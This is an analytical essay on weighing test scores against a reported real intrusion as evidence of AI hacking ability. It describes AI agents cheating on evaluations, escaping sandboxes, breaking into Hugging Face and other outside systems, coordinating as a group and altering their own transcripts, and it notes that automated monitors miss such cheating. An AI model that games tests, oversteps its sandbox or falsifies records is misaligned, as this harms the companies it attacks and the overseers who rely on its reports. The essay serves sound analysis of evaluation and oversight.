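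METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from the same runs differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how cheating is counted. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on several tasks, and in one it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. When METR (2026) counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon was about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the time horizon was over 270 hours, well beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Excluding those attempts would have left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

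AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, reports that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the scoring software, or attacked machines that were not part of the task, including the ones they were running on. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with Sol at 12.6%. These are probably underestimates, because AISI used an automated monitor that may miss some cases.

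When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind its published results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. This review can't account for cheating that the reviewers failed to notice.

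The most extreme case happened on a hacking test that AISI had misconfigured so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In July, the OpenAI agents that looked for a way to cheat also mostly had impossible tasks.

Breaking into the scoring system of a hacking test is itself hacking, and often harder than the task, whereas a model that steals the answers to a mathematics test shows nothing about its mathematical ability. OpenAI's agents compromised a real company while trying to cheat on ExploitGym, and none of that would have raised their scores. Developers who want a clean measure of one skill are right to discard such runs, but defenders who see only the cleaned score may miss the most worrying thing the model did.

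### What tests do better

Because testers control the conditions, they can change one at a time and measure the effect. When ExploitGym's researchers switched on standard defences, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, which gives defenders a rough measure of how much those defences help against a strong model. Nobody can rerun the Hugging Face intrusion with one more defence in place. Control also matters because the software around a model can affect its results. In Booz Allen's test, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models with a score of 13, but the ranking no longer held when Booz Allen paired the model with a cheap piece of additional software. In a real attack, an investigator may not know what software the attacker had built around the model.

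Testers also count failures. Mythos Preview finished a cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, so both can finish one, but Astra does so much more reliably. A record of only successful break-ins would not show that difference.

Testing successive models on the same tasks shows how fast they are improving. AISI tracks this with a time horizon for hacking tasks, using a stricter standard of 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Both estimates are based on a fixed limit on how much computing each attempt may use. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving.

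Comparisons like these stop working once a test becomes too easy. Both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range every time, so it now shows only differences in their speed and cost. The range took five months to build and became too easy after one round of testing.

Above all, a test can give warning before anyone gets hurt. AISI published its Mythos Preview results three months before the Hugging Face intrusion, along with advice to install updates promptly, control access and keep thorough logs. But the results covered small, weakly defended networks, and a company like Hugging Face could reasonably have thought its own network was larger and better defended.

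OpenAI had a more precise warning about its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out its highest risk level for hacking, "Critical". OpenAI stepped up the testing of its safeguards before release. The public sometimes learns of test results only after a model is released. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI launched the model the following week, and AISI published its results on 1 December.

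Testing carries its own risks. OpenAI's July test harmed a real company. AISI says it ran seven models 122 times on two ranges, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. Agents in those tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

How much time a warning gives defenders depends partly on how soon others can build an equally capable model. AISI found that the best models with downloadable weights performed about as well at hacking as the leading closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A joint study by AISI and its US counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), then found Kimi K3 well behind the newest closed models. On one set of 41 attack-building tasks, according to The Decoder, the leading US models took full control of the target in 20 and Kimi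 K3 in none. The gap may therefore be wider for the most recent jump in ability, and defenders may have somewhat longer than 4 to 7 months to prepare for it.

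## Why can a real intrusion be stronger evidence than a test score?

If the published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion are true, defenders can learn some things from it that the test results available in July 2026 could not show, because the agents carried out an attack from start to finish on a real target that nobody had prepared for them.

### One success disproves a claim of impossibility

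The July 2026 intrusion is enough to show that an AI model can break into a company's live network without a person directing it. A head of security who believed in June that this was impossible would have been wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which recreates parts of the incident in controlled experiments, notes that no attacker directed the agents and that they were doing their evaluation tasks.

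A single intrusion by an AI model disproves the claim that models can't carry one out, just as a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) takes the swan example from the philosopher Karl Popper and argues that close study of one case is a good way to find such exceptions. Failures are weaker evidence that a model can't do something, because a model that fails a hundred times might succeed with more time or better tools.

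A success on a test also disproves a claim, but a smaller one. When Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated company network in April, it disproved the claim that no model could finish one, but people could still doubt that the result would carry over to a real company. The Hugging Face intrusion in July left room only for narrower doubts, such as whether an agent could break into a real company alone, or whether a model could do it with its safeguards on.

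The intrusion isn't weaker evidence just because the agents were trying to cheat on a test. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of how well AI agents attack and repair software, describes the incident as demonstrating offensive capability and a failure of containment, "not merely answer lookup".

### A live system removes the gap between test and target

Every test simplifies the real task, and ExploitGym does so by giving an agent both the flaw and the source code. At Hugging Face the agents had to find the flaws themselves, a difficult step that the benchmark skips. OpenAI concludes from the incident that advanced models can discover and use new routes into real systems without access to the source code.

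AISI's ranges have no defenders, so they can't show how long a security team might take to respond. At Hugging Face, almost 58 hours passed between when the agents first stole data from the production systems and the last action that the company recovered. Most of that time fell on a weekend, when fewer people may have been at work. Another company might have responded faster or slower.

Tests had already provided good evidence that a model could find new flaws in real products. Epoch AI quotes Irregular's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several zero-days while attempting the FrontierCyber challenges, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. The new element in July was a company in operation, with its own mix of software, passwords and staff.

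### Nobody made sure that there was a way in

Test builders usually make sure that a solution exists, because otherwise they can't interpret a failure. This helps whoever takes the test, because continuing to search is worthwhile and the solution probably relies on a kind of weakness that experts already understood.

Hugging Face's engineers were trying to keep intruders out. The agents had to work out for themselves that the company might have something useful, then find a route that nobody had deliberately left open. According to Epoch AI, this took exploiting at least three previously unknown flaws across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

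But a real company's network isn't always harder to break into than one built for a test, because real companies make careless mistakes. An attacker who is willing to break into any company needs to find only one that has made such a mistake, whereas a model on a test range has to attack the network it is given.

This advantage of incidents over tests has also shrunk since July. Like a real target, AISI's Zero Energy range has no deliberate way in, and two newer OpenAI models have since compromised it. Tests can now give defenders some of the information that only a real intrusion offered in the summer.

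### The agents completed the whole attack

It is hard to predict from a model's scores on separate skills whether it can carry out a complete attack, because fairly small differences in those scores can greatly change the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has ten independent stages. A model that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time completes the attack only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. At 95% per stage, it completes the attack 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

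Real attacks don't follow this formula closely. An agent can retry a stage or go around it, which raises the chance of success, but it can also set off an alarm that ends the attack. Anyone who estimates the danger from separate skills has to guess at these effects. In July the agents completed every stage, from leaving their sandboxes to taking data out of Hugging Face, so nobody had to guess whether they could.

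AISI's ranges also test long sequences, so this is mainly an advantage over benchmarks like ExploitGym. But both kinds of test score each run separately. OpenAI found that the agents in July pooled their work and computing power, which made them far more capable together than any one of them might have been alone.

For some readers, the agents' cooperation mattered most. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, calls the attack a wake-up call because the agents formed a group, changed their own goals and made sacrifices for each other, which people have historically found very hard. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) took a more hopeful lesson from the same events. Its researchers saw that the agents had coordinated their work for days, and set up an experiment to test what similar agents would do if people deliberately gave them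 a problem worth solving.

Experiments can show how much of the cooperation was due to the models and how much to the situation, but an incident can't. In one experiment, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and gave half of them tasks they could not finish. Some agents posted on a message board that was not part of their assignment. When the researchers listed a mirror (a copy of a software repository) instead of the board, none of the 70 posted. If the board made no difference, a gap this large would come up by chance about 3 times in 10,000. Posting on a shared board therefore doesn't require an exceptional model, though breaking into Hugging Face may well have required one.

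### When can one case support a general claim?

One successful intrusion shows that an intrusion is possible, but defenders also want to know whether models can break into companies like theirs. A single success does not prove that, because the company that was breached may not be typical.

Flyvbjerg argues that a single case can nevertheless support a general claim if it is a *critical case*, one with strategic importance for the question. In one of his examples, a medical clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents were causing brain damage in workers. The clinic picked a workplace that followed all the safety rules instead of taking a random sample. If workers had brain damage even there, workers in less careful places probably had it too. Levy's *Case Studies*, an overview of such research designs, calls this a least likely case. If something happens where it was least likely to, it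 probably happens elsewhere too.

Flyvbjerg gives an example from physics, in which a coin or a piece of lead falls as fast as a feather inside a tube without air. Nobody needed to drop a large random sample of objects, because lead and feathers differ so much that a rule that holds for both should hold for nearly everything in between.

When OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, the incident looked like a least likely case, meaning one in which the models would be expected to fail. OpenAI described a highly isolated test environment that the models had to escape before they could attack anyone, and their target was a technology company able to detect them. If models could succeed under those conditions, an attacker who deliberately directed them at an ordinary business should have had an easier time.

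The details that came out in August weaken this argument because they show that the intrusion was easier than it had first appeared. The agents had in effect practised on the service they escaped through, and hundreds of them took part in the attack. They got into the company through a part of its system that processes files from outside users, which many businesses don't have.

Flyvbjerg made a similar mistake in his own research. He chose the Danish city of Aalborg to study power and town planning, believing that rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. If power could override planning in Aalborg, it could presumably do so anywhere. Halfway through, he realised that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also much more powerful than those elsewhere. He had missed this because researchers had studied local planning much more than local power. Aalborg was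 an *extreme case*, in which both forces were unusually strong.

The Hugging Face intrusion is probably an extreme case too. The isolation was unusually strict on paper, but the group of attackers was unusually large and persistent. Flyvbjerg points out that extreme cases often reveal more than typical ones because they involve more of the people and mechanisms in a situation. The incident supports the claim that a large group of advanced agents without the usual safeguards could get into many companies that are easier targets than Hugging Face. It supports the same claim about an agent working alone much less strongly.

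Another difference is that the clinic chose its workplace before it knew the result. Nobody chose Hugging Face as a test, and the public heard about the attack because it succeeded.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Researchers who study single cases have names for evidence of different strengths. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, describes a *straw in the wind* as evidence that weakly supports a claim but could also fit other explanations. A *smoking gun* is strong enough to establish the claim. A *hoop test* is a condition the claim has to meet to remain believable.

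A high test score only suggests that a model can break into a real company, because a model can do well on a test and still fail against a real target. A low score doesn't rule out the ability either, since the model may have refused the tasks. A well-documented intrusion is much closer to conclusive evidence.

Fairfield and Charman, in a book on case-study research, apply Bayesian reasoning to such evidence, which makes it possible to put numbers on the difference. The rule is

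new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a defender starts with a probability of 0.3 that models can intrude on a live network without human direction, which is odds of 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. All the numbers in this example are invented. A model then gets a high test score. If the defender thinks such a score has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. The new odds are 0.43 × 2.25 ≈ 0.96, which is a probability of 0.49.

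Suppose the defender instead reads a detailed report of a real intrusion. Such a report might have a 50% chance of appearing within the year if the claim is true and a 0.5% chance if it is false. The ratio is 100, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.3 to 0.98.

| Starting probability | Evidence | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | High test score | 2.25 | 0.49 |
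| 0.3 | Incident report, with false reports very rare | 100 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | Incident report, with false or exaggerated reports more common | 10 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | Incident report, with false reports very rare | 100 | 0.999 |

The ratio for an incident is finite because defenders have only a report of an intrusion, and a report can be wrong. A single real intrusion of this kind would settle the question, since none would ever happen if models could not do this. *Case Studies and Popperian Falsification*, a research note on Flyvbjerg's article, makes the related point that Popper considered all research findings fallible. Somebody who reports a black swan, for example, may have misidentified the bird.

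The chance of a false report therefore limits how much anyone should learn from an incident. If false or exaggerated reports were ten times as common, a report like this would have a 5% chance of appearing even if the claim were false. The ratio would fall from 100 to 10, and the new probability from 0.98 to 0.81. The report would still change the defender's estimate considerably more than the test score did.

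A likelihood ratio also applies to only one claim. The same report can be strong evidence that models can break into companies and very weak evidence about how much damage they will do. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes this point against the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thinks was reassured by the limited harm in the first case. Alexander compares this to feeling reassured about a hurricane because its outermost cloud brings only light rain. People should expect light rain at the edge whether or not the storm is a bad one, so the rain's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

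### Why well-informed people reacted so differently

Epoch AI accepted that the exact details of the attack would have been hard to predict, but cited five sets of test results to explain why the models' ability did not surprise it. AISI had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both consistently take over a simulated company network, which it estimated would take human experts several working days. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on web browsers, a Mythos model had built an attack more reliable than the best earlier human attempts. Mythos and Sol also scored far above the previous trend on Epoch AI's own index of these skills.

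The invented numbers show how someone could reach this position. Five independent test results with a ratio of 2.25 each have a combined ratio of 2.25⁵ ≈ 58, which would raise a reader's probability from 0.3 to 0.96 before the intrusion. The real results were not independent, because several tests simplified reality in the same ways, so a careful reader should have ended up somewhat lower. Epoch AI also wrote the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when it was easy to see which results mattered, but those results had been available beforehand and most of them supported the same conclusion.

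Alexander was even less impressed, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that nothing about the incident was "conceptually new or surprising". He argued that AI models had been finding strange ways to cheat on benchmarks for years and had recently become at least as good at hacking as the best people, so it was natural that one would hack somebody in order to cheat. In his later post, he found it hard to see things from the perspective of people who had changed their minds.

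Someone who thinks like this is in the last row of the table, with a starting probability of 0.9 or more. The incident is equally strong evidence for them, but they have very little left to learn from it. Still, going from 0.9 to 0.999 reduces their chance of being wrong from one in ten to about one in 900, and a company deciding whether to halt an expensive project could reasonably want that extra certainty.

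Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reacted much more strongly. NDTV quotes him calling it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". According to Forkast, he said this on the podcast Invest Like the Best, where he also suggested that the world may have to pace AI development so society has time to adapt. In 2023 he had criticised an open letter calling for a pause, saying it missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed.

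Alexander objected that Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected such an event. That may be too harsh. Altman could have been confident that models were able to hack companies but trusted OpenAI to contain its own, in which case the incident would have changed his mind about containment. He could also have thought the event likely and still been shaken when it happened. His remarks don't show which was true.

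Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on METR's investigation, was surprised by the findings even though she works on AI risk. She had expected a few agents that had broken out separately and were looking for the answers to their tasks. Instead, the investigation found large teams that were mostly looking for information about the scoring system. She was also surprised that the agents were willing to make sacrifices for the group and that they tried to falsify the records of their own work.

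Almost everything on her list concerns what the agents chose to do and how they organised themselves, which reflects propensity more than hacking skill. Epoch AI was not surprised by the agents' skill, and Alexander wrote both of his posts before the public knew the extent of the cooperation. So the three disagree less than they seem to, because they were reacting to different claims or different facts. According to Platformer, METR's report set off a new wave of alarm, and Cotra's post was one of two accounts that then started a new discussion of whether lawmakers should act faster.

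### Evidential weight and persuasive force

The table shows a report's evidential weight, which is how much it should change a careful reader's beliefs. This can be very different from its persuasive force, which is how much it changes people's beliefs in practice.

Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, argues that little about the Hugging Face incident was new. Reports from the previous nine months had described a largely automated hacking campaign by a Chinese state group, an AI-assisted attack on nine Mexican government agencies, an escape from a sandbox by Mythos Preview, and the JADEPUFFER ransomware. The essay says that these should already have made the danger clear, but that politicians did very little about them. The Hugging Face incident, by contrast, led the heads of a congressional subcommittee to call Altman in for a briefing. On the same day,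 fifteen state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its data.

Digital Spirits offers two explanations. First, the incident makes a good story, while people who work on AI policy too often rely on graphs that mean little to those in power. Second, it matters who tells the story. In July, a leading AI company announced that something serious had happened, whereas only a few specialist outlets covered JADEPUFFER, and Anthropic mentioned the Mythos Preview escape deep inside a 244-page document.

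These comparisons show that similar warnings can get very different amounts of attention. They are weaker evidence of why, because the cases also differ in substance. People directed the Chinese and Mexican campaigns, and Mythos Preview did not break into another company when it escaped. According to the essay's own footnote, OpenAI's models used a newly discovered flaw, which was a serious new development. The evidence therefore justified some of the extra attention.

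Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes calls for government action that had been building for months, beginning with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April. Readers who had half-believed the earlier reports may also have needed less evidence to be convinced in July. If so, those reports had more influence than the lack of an immediate response suggests.

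Who reports an intrusion also affects how strong the evidence is. OpenAI had the records of its own models, and it was admitting to something that could bring lawsuits and investigations. A company has little reason to invent such a story, so its account deserves a higher likelihood ratio than an outsider's guess from traces on a victim's machines. Alexander similarly argues that OpenAI would not make up an incident that forced it to pause training, though he would take this back if the company turned out to have had another reason for the pause.

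But a company also has an interest in how it tells the story, which can make people trust it less. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called OpenAI's announcement a "masterclass in branding and marketing". She complained that OpenAI made the incident sound less serious than it was by presenting it as a partnership with the company its models had attacked. This is a reason to doubt the announcement's tone, but not to doubt that the intrusion happened.

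Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the incident's implications in the week after the disclosure. Chris Krebs, who led the US government's cybersecurity agency during the first Trump administration, says in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that security leaders should warn their boards now. For a board near the 0.3 in the example, a real intrusion is better evidence than a test score and easier to understand.

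A test result can also lead to action without a dramatic story if people decide beforehand how they will respond to it. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was introducing new safeguards. The company said these steps were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The "Critical" cyber risk of its unreleased Astra model was also a reason, since OpenAI's own policy committed it to pausing development at that level. We cannot know whether OpenAI would have followed that policy as readily without the events of July.

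## How far can the published account of an incident be trusted?

People outside a company usually learn about an intrusion from a report by someone with a stake in the incident. In the Hugging Face case, several parties published accounts, so readers could compare them. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had reported a hacking campaign, but only Anthropic could see all the evidence behind its report.

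### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company named GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed that the group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations. The group targeted roughly 30 of them, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

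The reported number of victims grew as the news spread. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* says Anthropic claimed that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic's own report described about 30 targets and only a handful of successful breaches. If a handful means five, the success rate was about one in six.

Anthropic based its estimate of Claude's share of the work partly on speed. At the peak, the group's accounts made several requests per second, too fast for a person at a keyboard. This is good evidence that software was running the attack, but it doesn't show what percentage of the work Claude did, and Anthropic doesn't define what it was counting. In one of its examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for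 five to twenty minutes. People account for about 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples, so Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20% for the human share must measure something other than time.

The figure also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the operation was building the software that directed Claude, and that people built it. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, but said it was not fully automatic because it still needed a human operator.

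Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. For example, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness in its own product, so this is one of the more believable parts of the report. Because of these false claims, a count of successes based on Claude's own messages would have been too high.

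The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that defenders can search for in their own systems. He found nothing in it to act on, and said that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public.

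Sharing indicators privately helps the organisations that receive them, but not other defenders or readers who want to check the story. Published indicators would have let other companies look for the campaign in their own records, but probably couldn't have confirmed the 80 to 90% figure, because an address in a log doesn't show how much of the work a person did. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for evidence relevant to that figure. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results were.

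AISI's tests and the Hugging Face intrusion have since made the general claim more plausible by showing that newer models can carry out long attacks without human direction. They don't confirm how much an older model did in September 2025, and the best evidence on that is still in Anthropic's records. Klein's interview added detail about the campaign, most of which made it look less autonomous than the headline figure suggests.

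### Which facts about the Hugging Face intrusion have independent support?

The Hugging Face case is much better documented. The victim, the company running the models, the maker of the software the models escaped through, and a team of outside researchers all published accounts. But four accounts are more reliable than one only where they draw on separate evidence.

The strongest evidence dates from before the companies shared their findings. Hugging Face published its first notice without knowing who had attacked it, so OpenAI had no chance to influence the wording. The credentials, storage account and server name that linked the two investigations on 20 July are also very unlikely to have matched by chance.

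Later documents are less independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical timeline and gave the company access to its programme for security defenders. But according to the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face also did its own check, comparing logs from the attackers' outside base with logs from its own platform.

The software maker's account adds evidence that anyone can inspect. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and JFrog released a repaired version. The release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws, while Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* counts nine. Neither number shows how many flaws the agents used in the attack, because OpenAI's models found some of them in the review afterwards.

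JFrog has a product to protect, which affects how it describes the incident. It wrote that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but that depends on which event is counted as the first. By OpenAI's dates, ten days passed between the first administrator-level break-in and OpenAI's report to JFrog.

The table shows who had evidence for some of the main claims.

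| Claim | Who had evidence for it |
| --- | --- |
| An attacker got into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face and OpenAI, each from its own records |
| The attackers were OpenAI's models | Both companies, from details that matched |
| The models used unknown flaws in Artifactory | OpenAI and JFrog |
| Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July | Hugging Face, supported by METR's reading of the agents' transcripts |
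| About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack | METR, from data that OpenAI supplied |
| The agents read very little customer data | Mainly Hugging Face |
| The breach of OpenAI's own systems did not affect its customers | OpenAI |

The evidence for the two most reassuring claims, both about customers, comes mainly from the companies whose customers would be affected. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. But it also lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist its lawyers, so CrowdStrike's review was not the same as a public audit.

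OpenAI was slow to publish details that others could check. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts. OpenAI's full report followed in August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that it still omitted the agents' prompt and contained no code, whereas Hugging Face had published both code and evidence from its systems. METR filled part of the gap by reporting that each agent was instructed to use only the flaw specified in its task.

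### Was it a marketing stunt?

Alderson writes in *The first known runaway AI agent* that most commentators seemed to suspect OpenAI of seeking publicity. InfoQ (2026) describes a narrower suspicion, that the phrase "rogue AI" hyped what were really sandbox escapes and badly configured systems.

The evidence strongly suggests that OpenAI did not invent or stage the attack. Alderson points out that Hugging Face published its notice five days before OpenAI came forward. By then, Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. A hoax would have required Hugging Face to mislead the authorities and its own customers, and JFrog to take part by issuing fixes for its own product.

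Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, wondered how OpenAI could have failed to notice, and found a plausible explanation in Alderson's post. OpenAI was probably running a huge number of benchmarks at once, perhaps on several versions of the model. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, which fits this explanation.

The admission was also against OpenAI's interests, which is a reason to believe it. It carried a risk of lawsuits, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Platformer reports that safety experts thought the incident met OpenAI's own threshold for halting development. OpenAI also shut down the research model and others in its family.

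But OpenAI had less choice about admitting its connection to the intrusion than this argument assumes. By 20 July, Hugging Face had an OpenAI server's name in its evidence and an open report with law enforcement, so the connection would probably have come out anyway. The admission is therefore weaker evidence of candour than if nobody else had known. This hardly weakens the case that the intrusion happened, because the matching records already establish that.

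A weaker version of the objection is that OpenAI presented a real security failure as proof of how powerful its models are. Platformer, whose author has a fiancé at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, doubts that any such benefit would outweigh the risk of a model that nobody can control. That is a good reason to think OpenAI didn't want the incident, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI would describe it afterward.

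OpenAI's first statement gives this version some support. It called the incident unprecedented, referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged other defenders to apply for access to its models. It also described the test environment as highly isolated, without mentioning that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory in June. An escape from a highly isolated environment sounds more impressive than one through a service that agents had already compromised.

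Critics questioned the statement's tone before they knew about the earlier break-in. Kudelski Security thought it read more like feature marketing than an incident summary. TechCentral.ie accepted that something real had happened but found the phrase "escaping containment" very flattering to OpenAI.

Some attempts to play down the incident go too far, though. The agents got into accounts on other services with credentials that were already public, so the Georgetown researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer is fair to say of those accounts, in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, that "the front door was left open". But that description doesn't fit Hugging Face's production systems, where the agents also had to find new flaws. The agents had orders to attack software but no orders to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions ruled out other routes to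 the answer. An expert quoted by Scientific American was therefore only partly right to say that the model did what somebody asked and so had not gone rogue.

Hugging Face had its own interests in how the incident was described. It had to tell customers that attackers had got in through a service that processes uploaded data, and advise them to replace their access tokens. Such a breach is less embarrassing if the attacker was an unprecedented AI than if it was an ordinary attacker. The company also hosts open models, and in its notice it recommended that defenders keep a capable model ready on their own machines. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used OpenAI's announcement to argue for broad access to AI.

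Both companies benefit if people think the attack was extremely sophisticated, so their agreement that it was is weaker evidence than it seems. Their agreement about which systems the agents reached is more convincing, because Hugging Face had an incentive to report fewer.

### How independent was the METR inquiry?

The closest thing to an outside check on OpenAI's account is the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI also had the researchers include a question about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

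Other important subjects were outside the researchers' scope: how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security breach went, how well OpenAI had investigated it, and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

The inquiry nearly missed much of what happened. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. On the second visit, they picked random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find who had written them. Cotra, one of the three researchers, told Dwarkesh in *Ajeya Cotra* that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents on the board. OpenAI then provided more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. Another check, using 100 random messages, indicated that METR now had well over 95% of the relevant agents' activity on the board, or a bit over 90% after allowing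 for gaps in individual transcripts. Cotra says the main findings came from the third visit.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, as many were millions of words or word fragments long. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. But Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Of the Sol agents doing the reading, one overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying but could not rule it out.

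The agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the changes METR found were small tests, but it may have missed others. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the attackers, so the researchers couldn't question it or rerun the situation with, say, only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still misbehaved.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions.

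Some critics argue that, under these terms, the inquiry shouldn't be called independent. The company under investigation chose the dates, could cut the text and will decide whether the same people get access next time. It also gets credit for being open. The critics would prefer investigators with legal powers, like those who examine air crashes in the United States. They are especially concerned that the inquiry didn't cover the agents' breach of OpenAI itself, which may have been the more dangerous event.

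METR says in its defence that it took no payment beyond the credits, stands by its conclusions and got far more access than it had first arranged. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they reported gaps in the data, and gave them transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. The researchers could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without help from AI.

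The critics are right about the scope of the inquiry, which can't support any claim about what happened after 13 July. But on the day OpenAI published its explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, METR published a different one, which it probably would not have done if OpenAI had controlled the conclusions.

### How the story changed

The early accounts made the attacker sound like a single agent. Hugging Face's timeline referred to "the agent", and OpenAI's first statement alternated between "the models" and "the model". According to Cotra, even METR's researchers arrived thinking that perhaps three agents were involved. Hugging Face's mistake is understandable because it relied heavily on logs from one outside machine that many agents shared.

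The explanation of the models' motive also changed. OpenAI wrote in July that "all evidence suggests" the models were focused on finding a solution to the benchmark, and that they took test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face also believed the models had come to steal the answers, but said this was an inference.

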